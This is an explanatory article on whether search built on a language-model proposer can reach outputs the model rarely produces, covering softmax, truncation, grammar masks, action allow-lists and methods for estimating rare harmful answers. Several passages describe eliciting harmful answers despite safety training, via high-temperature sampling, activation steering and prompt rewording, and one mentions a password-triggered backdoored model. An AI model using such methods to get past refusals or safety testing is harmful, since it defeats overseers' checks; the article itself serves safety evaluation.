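# Support and probability mass in arguments that language models restrict search

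## Which outputs are ruled out entirely

A search program can use a language model as its proposer, the source of candidate steps, plans or answers. The program scores the candidates, for example by running a test, and keeps the best ones. Some safety arguments hold that such a search can find only what the model would have said anyway. They rest on the exclusion claim, that a search cannot return what its proposer would not propose.

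The exclusion claim requires some outputs to have a probability of exactly zero. A language model on its own gives no output a probability of zero. At each step it computes a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Since e raised to any finite power is positive and the sum is finite, even a token with a very negative score has a probability above zero.

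The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is positive too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *The Invisible Leash?*: with finite scores and no mask, every finite completion that the generation rules permit has positive probability. This includes strings that could never occur in training. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts the same text the same way. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "than" as one token, so the spelling "tha" plus "n" never appears in tokenized training data. The model still gives such spellings positive probability, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. Safety training only moves the scores further, so it does not reduce any string's probability to zero either.

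A vocabulary of four tokens might have scores of 5, 2, 0 and −5. Raising e to each score gives 148.4, 7.39, 1 and 0.0067, which add up to 156.8. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 and 0.00004. The last token is rare but still possible, and would come up roughly once in 23,000 draws.

### Zeros from the sampler

Most sampling software sets some tokens' probabilities to zero after the softmax, a practice called truncation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defined top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It sets the rest to zero and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. With p at 0.95, the first token of the example falls just short, but adding the second takes the total to 0.994, so the last two tokens get a probability of exactly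 zero. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and greedy decoding keeps only the most likely one. Temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax, changes the probabilities without setting any to zero.

| Sampling rule | Score 5 | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.762 | 0.170 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
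| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p at 0.95 | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same model and the same scores, top-p rules out the third token at the usual temperature of 1 but allows it at temperature 2. Such settings are routine; for example, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 as the recommended values for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. If the sampler applies the temperature first, those values rule out all but the first of the four tokens above.

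Truncation excludes many exact wordings. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the next token in human-written text fell outside the set a sampler would have kept. Averaged over five open models, top-k at 10 cut off about 18% of the tokens and top-k at 50 about 8%. Top-p cut off 8% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.95. If each token independently had a 4% chance of being cut off, a sampler could reproduce fewer than two in a hundred human passages of 100 tokens word for word. The losses are probably not independent, and the paper warns against inferring passage-level reachability from token-level rates, but the figures roughly suggest that a truncated model cannot exactly reproduce a good deal of what people write.

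The exclusion claim concerns plans and answers, and removing one wording does not rule out a plan. If a model is drafting a plan to copy private files to an outside server and the cut removes "exfiltrate" at the key position, "upload", "back up" or "send a copy" may well remain, and any of them can express the same plan. The model could in principle even produce "exfiltrate" from other tokens, since the same text can be split into tokens in many ways (Vieira and colleagues count hundreds for "Hello, world"). But those alternatives are usually improbable and likely to be removed by the same cut, so the plan is more likely to survive through paraphrase.

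The set of removed tokens also changes with every context. In the example, top-p at 0.95 removes a token with probability 0.006. When a model spreads its probability evenly over 500 tokens, at 0.002 each, the same rule keeps 475 of them, though each is less likely than the token it removed in the example. Other rules behave similarly. Min-p, for instance, keeps any token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) treats the permitted set in general as a function of the text so far. A word that is impossible at the start of a sentence may be available ten tokens later. To exclude a plan, truncation would have to block every wording of it at every position where it could start, and nobody designs these rules to do that.

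Truncation is meant to remove mistakes. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model is trained to approximate. Harmful text that people have written also has nonzero probability in that distribution, so the guarantee does not exclude it. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) acknowledges that aggressive truncation by any method may also filter out a correct answer when the right token is very rare.

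*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attacks on its safety-trained models succeeded more often as temperature, top-p or top-k increased. Temperature had the largest effect, and the truncation settings, top-p and top-k, had a milder one. Tighter truncation therefore seems to make harmful answers rarer without eliminating them.

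Combined with high temperature, truncation may even help a model produce answers it would otherwise refuse to give. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that on models whose accuracy holds up, truncation brought no gain over plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. On models whose accuracy collapses at 1.3, every truncation rule improved it. Truncation thus makes high temperatures usable, and high temperatures weaken refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at temperature 2, each with a fixed truncation scheme. Of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, between 14.5% and 38%, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Some of those prompts were harmless and should have been answered, so these percentages are not rates of harm. They do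 show that truncation removed the gibberish but still let the models bypass their refusals.

Less aggressive decoding rules recover part of the lost diversity. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested samplers that drop tokens below a probability floor, instead of keeping a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the total probability. At comparable retained probability, these samplers cut off 4% to 5% of human tokens, compared with 8.8% for top-p at 0.9. They describe the blind spot as a property of the model and the decoding rule together. This is a problem for safety arguments that rely on the blind spot, because whoever runs the search chooses the decoding rule, and with open weights that could be anyone.

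### Greedy decoding, length limits and rounding

Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of truncation, since it leaves one answer to a given prompt and excludes every other. Whether that helps depends on which answer is left, and that answer reveals little about the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but sampling 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1 produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, greedy decoding left a harmful answer to 16.6% of the requests.

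A length limit gives probability zero to every answer longer than the limit. A single call limited to 500 words therefore cannot produce a 10,000-word document. The limit does not rule out a harmful plan that fits in 500 words, and a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds it earlier results, can produce a longer output in parts.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small power of e can be rounded to exactly zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives that in standard 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to a token's term once its score trails the top score by more than about 103. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) lists a threshold near 92. The widest gap in the four-token example is only 10. A gap of 103 corresponds to a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁵, so rounding at this stage excludes only tokens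 that no search would have reached anyway. Coarser formats round to zero at smaller gaps. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when an already trained GPT-2 was converted to lower-precision formats, some word probabilities became zero and the average loss, which measures prediction error, became infinite. Storing the probabilities and losses in full precision fixed this.

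The random draw can thin out the tail earlier than the softmax does. One common method adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest total. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) showed that this noise cannot exceed about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, so very unlikely tokens win less often than they should. By the paper's formula, a least likely token with a true probability of one in a hundred million comes up roughly 400 times too rarely. The flaw visibly reduced variety in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over many steps, but ordinary token-by-token generation showed no notable problem. *GRAFT* (2026) likewise measured the tail probability of the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, at 0.993 of the correct value, with an uncertainty of 0.011. That test used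 400,000 draws, too few to reveal much about one-in-a-hundred-million tokens. The number format determines where these gaps fall, and switching to 64-bit arithmetic closes most of them without changing the model.

### Masks and lists of permitted actions

Grammar masks are designed to give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. The decoder tracks which tokens the grammar allows next, for example in a database query, and adds minus infinity to the scores of all the others. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines a hard mask this way. Because the masked scores are no longer finite, the softmax gives those tokens zero probability.

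Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, used such masks to stop models from inventing names in code. Wherever the program refers to a variable, a column or a command-line option, their mask allows only names that exist at that point. In a difficulty-controlled test where models could choose column names freely, all 90 generated queries referred to a column that was not in the database. The mask rules out such references by construction, and this guarantee held for models from 0.6 billion to 236 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues contrast the mask with prompting and fine-tuning, which can make a bad name unlikely but still allow the model to generate it.

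Restricting a model's output to a grammar rules out some outputs entirely, based only on their form. The grammar still leaves open the algorithm, the purpose of the query and the order of the commands. For example, a grammar that allows every valid database statement also allows one that deletes the customer table.

Masks can also change the relative probabilities of the strings they allow. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a toy grammar with 17 valid strings, all equally likely under the model, of which only one starts with 0. Rescaling the probabilities of the valid strings to sum to 1 would give that string a probability of 1/17. The mask gives it 1/2 because, at the first step, it checks only whether any valid string starts with 0, not how many do. A harmful string that the grammar allows can become more likely in the same way.

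Scaffolds can apply the same idea to actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action from a finite list, deterministic code outside the model checks the proposal against a policy, and a trusted adapter carries out the action if the code allows it. If the check is correct and every action passes through it, no model output can trigger an action that is off the list or that the policy denies. The model can still suggest such an action in text, but the system won't carry it out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a simpler version in which the model picks among predefined tool calls and never receives their results.

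This guarantee is the strongest form of exclusion for actions, and it doesn't depend on the model's training. It would still hold if the model were replaced with a random token generator or a model trained to do harm. It therefore doesn't support the argument that a search is safe because its proposer learned from human text or learned to refuse.

How much the list excludes depends on how broad its permitted actions are. An action such as "run this shell command", with a free text field and no further check on its contents, permits nearly everything the list would otherwise exclude. Narrow actions can also be combined into many different plans. Twenty permitted actions in sequences of ten make about ten trillion possible plans, and checking each action separately excludes none of them.

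### One run and many runs

A search can also miss an output simply because the output was never sampled. Suppose a tree search samples five candidate next steps from the proposer at each point, and an evaluator, the program that scores candidates, picks among them. The evaluator can't pick any other step at that point. When hundreds of next steps are plausible, a single run leaves out nearly all of the branches.

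When a search samples five candidate steps from a language model, another run may draw a different five. A step with a 1% chance on each draw appears in about one such set in twenty. Any branch with positive probability under the sampling rule can be drawn in a new run, and the chance that it never appears shrinks towards zero as the number of independent runs grows. A developer who finds no harmful plan in one search tree has therefore learned little about whether later trees will contain one. Results stated for a fixed number of samples, such as the "empirical support" of Wu and colleagues (the questions on which a model gets at least one verified success), likewise don't rule out what further samples might produce.

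This reasoning assumes that each run uses fresh randomness. If the program always takes the five most likely steps, or reuses one random seed, a repeat run on the same prompt builds the same tree with the same omissions. The method in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* avoids repeats by listing distinct branches of the truncated tree one after another. Given enough time, such a search would reach every finite branch inside the truncation, but none outside it unless someone changed the threshold or the prompt.

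## How many samples a rare answer takes

Repeated runs will eventually produce any answer with a positive probability, but this may take three runs or far longer than the age of the universe. Let p be the probability that one sample from the proposer is a hit. Then n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let W be the average number of samples needed to get an answer that has probability p. The first sample misses with probability 1 − p, and after a miss it takes another W samples on average. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand takes a thousand samples on average. Drawing 1/p samples gives about a 63% chance of at least one hit, and a 95% chance takes about three times as many. When n is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of a hit in n samples is close to np.

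| Probability per sample | Average wait | Chance of a hit in 100 samples | In 10,000 | In 1 million | In 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 0.63 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.63 | almost 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
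| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹ |

All of these answers are possible, but whether a search can find them depends on how many samples it draws. An answer with probability 10⁻⁶ is very unlikely to appear in a hundred samples but almost certain to appear in ten million.

Runs with many model calls are no longer unusual. *Live Science* reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. If each agent made one model call a minute, which is a guess, the run used about 53 million calls over 880,000 agent-hours. In that many independent samples, you would expect an answer with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to appear once. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because an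 agent's later calls build on its earlier ones and so aren't independent.

Ordinary use produces even more samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure of roughly 10¹⁵ tokens a month for Gemini models. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is a trillion answers a month, so the billion samples in the table's last column amount to less than an hour of traffic. An answer with probability 10⁻¹² would turn up about once a month. An answer with probability 10⁻³⁰ would take around 10¹⁷ years, which makes it practically impossible to find by plain repeated sampling.

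### One plan has many wordings

Each p in the table is the total probability of all the answers that would count as a hit. The probability of one exact text is usually far smaller. If an answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each of two options a probability of 1/2 at every token, each possible text has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. That is far below the bottom row of the table, but the model produces a text this improbable every time it answers.

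Suppose that a plan depends on only 20 of those choices, and that either option will do at the other 180. The plan then has 2¹⁸⁰ wordings, with a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A million samples would have about a 61% chance of including at least one of them. Judging whether the plan is reachable from the probability of a single wording would underestimate the plan's probability by a factor of about 10⁵⁴.

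A text can also be more likely than any single natural answer and still rarely be sampled. The number of natural ways to continue a text grows exponentially with length, so each one's share of the probability shrinks exponentially. The probability of a repetitive text shrinks much more slowly. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting to repeat a word, and then a 99% chance of continuing at each of the next 200 tokens. The full string has a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. That is far higher than the probability of any single natural answer in the example above, but a sampler would still return the string only about once in 7.5 million draws.

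Dorman and colleagues found text of this kind in TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They looked for story continuations that scored as unusually hard to read. The extreme cases were often repetitive, such as one about a character named "Trurururu" in which the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. Nobody would write this, and its readability score was well outside the range of the training data, but the model gave it a high probability. A search for the single most probable string may therefore return one that ordinary sampling almost never produces.

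### How training changes the wait

Training moves probability between outputs, so an answer that once took thousands of samples may later take one. Wu and colleagues measured this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to a maths problem, and training makes answers that pass more likely. They compared models' empirical support before and after training. A question is in a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check. If each sampled answer passes with probability s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so n samples will usually miss questions where s is far below 1/n.

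Their main test compared a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to ProRL, the same model after unusually long reinforcement learning. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question in maths, up to 2,048 in most other subjects, and up to 16,384 on some tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so s describes the model with that truncation applied.

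| Puzzle | Base model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget shown | Base model at that budget | ProRL at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet (moving boxes on a grid) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
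| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring, the task is to colour each point in a network so that no two linked points match. On the hard version, the base model solved 12% of the puzzles on the first attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but both had solved all of them by 2,048 attempts. The base model had solved 46% by its eighth attempt and 80% by its 32nd, but it needed more than a thousand to solve the last few. On the dice puzzles, the base model solved none within four attempts, 54% within 2,048 and all of them within 8,192, so a tester who stopped at four would have concluded that it could not solve them.

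Trained models also failed on some questions that their base models had solved. A later version, ProRL-1.5B-v2, gained 48 questions that its base model had not solved and lost 175 that it had. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. All eight trained models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, lost more questions than they gained overall. Some of the differences were small. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16 questions and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

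The losses are surprising in theory. Wu and colleagues prove that if training multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, the expected success rate could not fall, whatever the number of attempts. For example, suppose correct answers have a combined probability of one in 10,000, and the update weights each one 10,000 times as heavily as a wrong answer. Their combined probability rises to about a half, and none becomes rarer relative to the others. Real training doesn't raise every correct answer's probability by the same factor, presumably because the model learns from a limited sample of answers and because changes made for one question affect its answers to others.

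The training method also matters. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training one maths model on the same dataset: DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. On the Minerva problem set, the DAPO model scored 41% with one attempt per problem, and the fine-tuned model scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 67%, the original model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. Supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss on any of the six maths tests at 256 attempts, while DAPO caused a net loss on four.

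Some of the lost successes may have had little value. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 93.3% within 8,192 attempts, and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 99.97% chance of hitting the right answer to any given problem at least once in 8,192 tries. The base model may have got some of its extra answers by varied guessing, which training then reduced. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may look only at the final answer. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning looks better on a measure that also requires correct reasoning. In a search, however, a lucky guess still counts as a success if the evaluator checks only the final answer.

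Others argue that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can reach. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL's developers hold that the limits appear mainly in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that gains elsewhere can be substantial. The puzzle results give them some support. On the puzzle with 20 points to colour, the base model solved nothing in its first two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% on its first. The base model had reached 90% by 4,096 attempts and was still improving, so the gap seems to be in how many attempts each model needs. The gap on Boxnet is harder to explain this way. The base model needed 16,384 attempts to reach 34.5%, a level ProRL had passed by 1,024, and the results don't show whether the base model would ever catch up.

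Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for such gains. The trained model may write its answers more reliably in the format that the checker accepts, and it may get better at combining steps that it could already do some of the time. A task with 20 steps, each of which succeeds half the time, succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the task succeeds 12% of the time. The average number of samples needed for a correct answer falls from about a million to about eight, even though every correct answer had a positive probability from the start.

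The argument over whether training "expands" a model is therefore mostly about how many samples to allow. The 20-step example is the worrying one for safety. A harmful plan made of ordinary steps could go from one in a million samples to one in eight because the model became more reliable at those steps, even if nobody trained it on the plan. A plan that was rare in tests before such training may not be rare afterward.

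### When no sample is a hit

A run of n samples without a hit still puts an upper limit on p. The 95% limit is the value of p at which the probability of n misses in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 0.05, which is approximately 3/n. For 8,192 samples, Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

If p is 10⁻⁴, a run of 8,192 samples would still contain no hit about 44% of the time, but a moderately larger run would find the answer. If p is 10⁻³⁰, even a much larger run would practically never find it. To show by direct sampling that p is below 10⁻⁹, a developer would need about three billion samples without a hit, and the result would apply only to the prompt tested.

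The evaluator's mistakes also limit how accurate the estimate can be. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, direct sampling will give an estimate of about 10⁻⁴ even for a model that never produces the harmful answer. If it overlooks certain kinds of harm, the estimate will be too low, and more samples won't correct this.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a different model that produces hits more often. Angell and colleagues, whose 10,000-sample tests found many harmful answers that greedy decoding had missed, built such models by adding a vector to a safety-trained model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that is 5,000 times likelier under the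 altered model counts as 1/5,000 of a hit. Averaged over many samples, these weights estimate the original model's p, provided the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

The estimates become erratic if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or let the altered model write only the first part of an answer. With these adjustments, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain an average of 0.05 hits.

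Some of their estimates are much lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Their comparison runs used 10,000 direct samples, too few to confirm a probability that small. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Estimating p with less computation let them test how much it depends on the wording of a request. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any jailbreak tricks. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The most effective rewording raised it to 0.28, so the average number of samples needed to get a harmful answer fell from almost 8,000,000 to about 4. A search that can reword its own prompts, as many agent programs can, doesn't have to keep sampling the original prompt until the rare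 answer appears.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods reach a rare event through a series of more likely stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion might have nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. A few hundred samples at each stage give a rough estimate of that stage's probability, and multiplying the nine estimates gives an estimate of p. The hard part is recognising which samples are getting closer to a hit.

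Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to partly written answers. Their program starts many answers, each with an equal share of the total probability. After every few tokens, it sorts them into groups by the model's internal activations or, later on, by a harmfulness score. It then copies answers in small groups, drops some in large ones, and adjusts their shares so that each group keeps its total. At the end, it estimates p by adding up the shares of the answers that count as hits. The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it very noisy.

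On a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ with 14,336 samples per run. Direct sampling with that budget would find no toxic story in about five runs out of six. By their calculation, the best version of their method was only 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself. The version that grouped partial stories only by how toxic they already looked did worse than direct sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from a story's first words whether it will turn toxic.

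The reference value is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues took it from about a million direct samples, which at this rate contain only 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be off by a quarter. They also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, but the harmful answers they report had probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, so those tests don't show how well the method works for much rarer answers from a modern model.

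Samples from Liu and colleagues' method remain useful if the definition of harm changes. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after a run, estimates from the better versions of the method stayed within about 2% of the reference value. Importance sampling aimed at the original threshold gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on stories that met the stricter definition and missed many that met only the looser one.

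Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, but for a simpler problem. They used models with one to four layers and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. Reference values from about four billion random inputs were already available. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of the models' activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates.

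Which error matters more depends on the use. Overestimating a dangerous answer's probability might delay the release of a safe model, while underestimating it could make the answer look practically impossible to sample. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the method that tended to overestimate scored better than their own.

For some events, no method that has to find an example will work. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, an earlier post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password would pose a similar problem for testers. ARC's alternative is to fit a probability distribution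 to the model's internal values and extend it into the range where no samples fall. In ARC's experiments on small models, this did worse than importance sampling, although it would still give an estimate where importance sampling finds no examples. ARC also corrected all the estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

### Editing samples and testing closed models

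Dorman and colleagues used a method from physics that repeatedly edits one answer. Each step cuts the text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours the rare property. A correction afterwards recovers the original probabilities. With about the same number of tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. In the far tail, doubling the length of the runs sometimes changed an estimate by nearly its own size, so those figures are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The method also requires a score that rises gradually towards the rare property. Readability provides one, but a test that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't show whether an edit has brought the answer closer to the property.

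In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a method that needs no access to a model's internals. They generated artificial prompts, kept the 10% that drew the longest responses, varied those, and repeated the process. Using 3,700 queries, they estimated that about one prompt in 3,000 made Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, produce at least 20,000 tokens. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would produce only about one such response on average.

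Here p is the share of prompts that cause the behaviour, not the chance that a single prompt produces a rare answer. Its value depends heavily on how the prompts are generated. When Eshra and colleagues built prompts from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates of p for open-weight models changed by up to a factor of a hundred. They checked the accuracy of their estimates only where direct sampling was also practical, and make no claim about it for much rarer events.

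### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer can test only a small fraction of the prompts that users will send. Using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the developer can estimate how likely the worst of the remaining prompts are to produce a harmful answer. Suppose a fraction f of prompts have a harmful-answer probability above some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated samples. If f is too small to observe, the developer fits a curve to the highest probabilities in the test set and extends it to estimate f.

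Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to forecast the worst cases among the other 70% with fair accuracy. The test was lenient because a random split can put different wordings of the same request in both groups. An earlier forecasting method, by Jones and colleagues, used the probability of one fixed harmful text in place of the probability of any harmful answer, which took too much computation to measure. This substitute leaves out every other wording of the same harm.

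These forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. An attacker chooses prompts that work, and a search program does much the same by keeping the most successful ones. The fraction f that a developer measured on ordinary requests doesn't apply to prompts selected this way.

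## Tree search that ranks branches by the model's probabilities

Repeated sampling starts every answer from the beginning and needs 1/p samples on average to find an answer with probability p. A tree search keeps its partial answers as nodes in a tree and picks one to expand next, adding a new node for each possible next step. The model has already given every partial answer a probability, so ranking nodes by probability requires no extra model calls.

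### Levin tree search

A node's probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) showed that a search that always expands the most probable node can run forever without reaching a solution that has positive probability. In the paper's example, the tree starts with two branches of probability 1/2. The left branch is an endless chain that never splits, so every node on it keeps a probability of 1/2. The right branch splits into two equally likely branches at every step, so every node below its first node has a probability of at most 1/4. The search follows the chain forever and never expands those nodes.

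Softmax gives every token a probability below 1, so a chain normally loses probability as it grows. Truncation can stop this loss and so allow an endless chain. At top-p 0.95, a token with probability 0.99 is the only one kept, and renormalizing raises its probability to 1. If the model starts repeating itself and gives each repeated token that much probability, a search that ranks by probability alone will follow the repetition up to the length limit.

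Levin tree search, which Orseau and colleagues adapted from a 1973 method by Leonid Levin, divides each node's depth by its probability and expands the node with the lowest result:

1. Put the starting point, called the root, on a list of unexpanded nodes.
2. Take the node with the lowest d/π off the list.
3. If it is a solution, stop.
4. Otherwise, add its children to the list and go back to step 2.

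Suppose the proposer gives first step A a probability of 0.9 and first step B a probability of 0.1, and every later step splits evenly in two. The ratio of depth to probability is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for A and 10 for B. The search expands A, then A's two children, whose ratios are 2/0.45, or about 4.4. The next nodes on A's side have ratios of 3/0.225, or about 13.3, so the search expands B first, as its fifth node counting the root. Under the most-probable-first rule, B would be the 17th, because twelve deeper nodes on A's side also have probabilities above 0.1.

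### The bound and its proof

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, state the guarantee that the search expands at most 1 + d/π nodes by the time it reaches a solution with depth d and probability π. If there are several solutions, the one with the lowest d/π sets the limit.

Let c be the solution's cost, d/π. Along any path, depth increases and probability never does, so cost increases. The search therefore expands nodes in order of cost, and every node it expands before the solution has cost at most c. This includes the leaves of the expanded tree, the nodes where its paths end, so each leaf's depth is at most c times its probability. Every expanded node except the root lies on a path to some leaf, and each such path has as many nodes below the root as the leaf's depth. The number of expanded nodes is thus at most 1 plus the sum of the leaf depths,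 which is at most 1 plus c times the sum of the leaf probabilities.

That last sum cannot exceed 1. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis compare the probability to a litre of water that splits among the tree's branches. The leaves together collect at most a litre, however unevenly the water splits.

A solution at depth 10 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if each of its ten steps has a 10% chance. The bound for the tree search is the depth divided by this probability, or 10¹¹ expansions. Repeated sampling would also take 10¹¹ steps on average, because it would need an average of 10¹⁰ samples of ten steps each. But the tree search never exceeds its bound, while sampling has about a 5% chance of taking more than three times its average.

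The search can expand fewer nodes than the bound. If every node has ten equally likely next steps, the search first expands all 1.1 billion nodes above depth 10, then up to ten billion at depth 10. The total is 9 to 90 times smaller than the bound. Even 1.1 billion expansions is about 20 times the earlier guess of 53 million model calls for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

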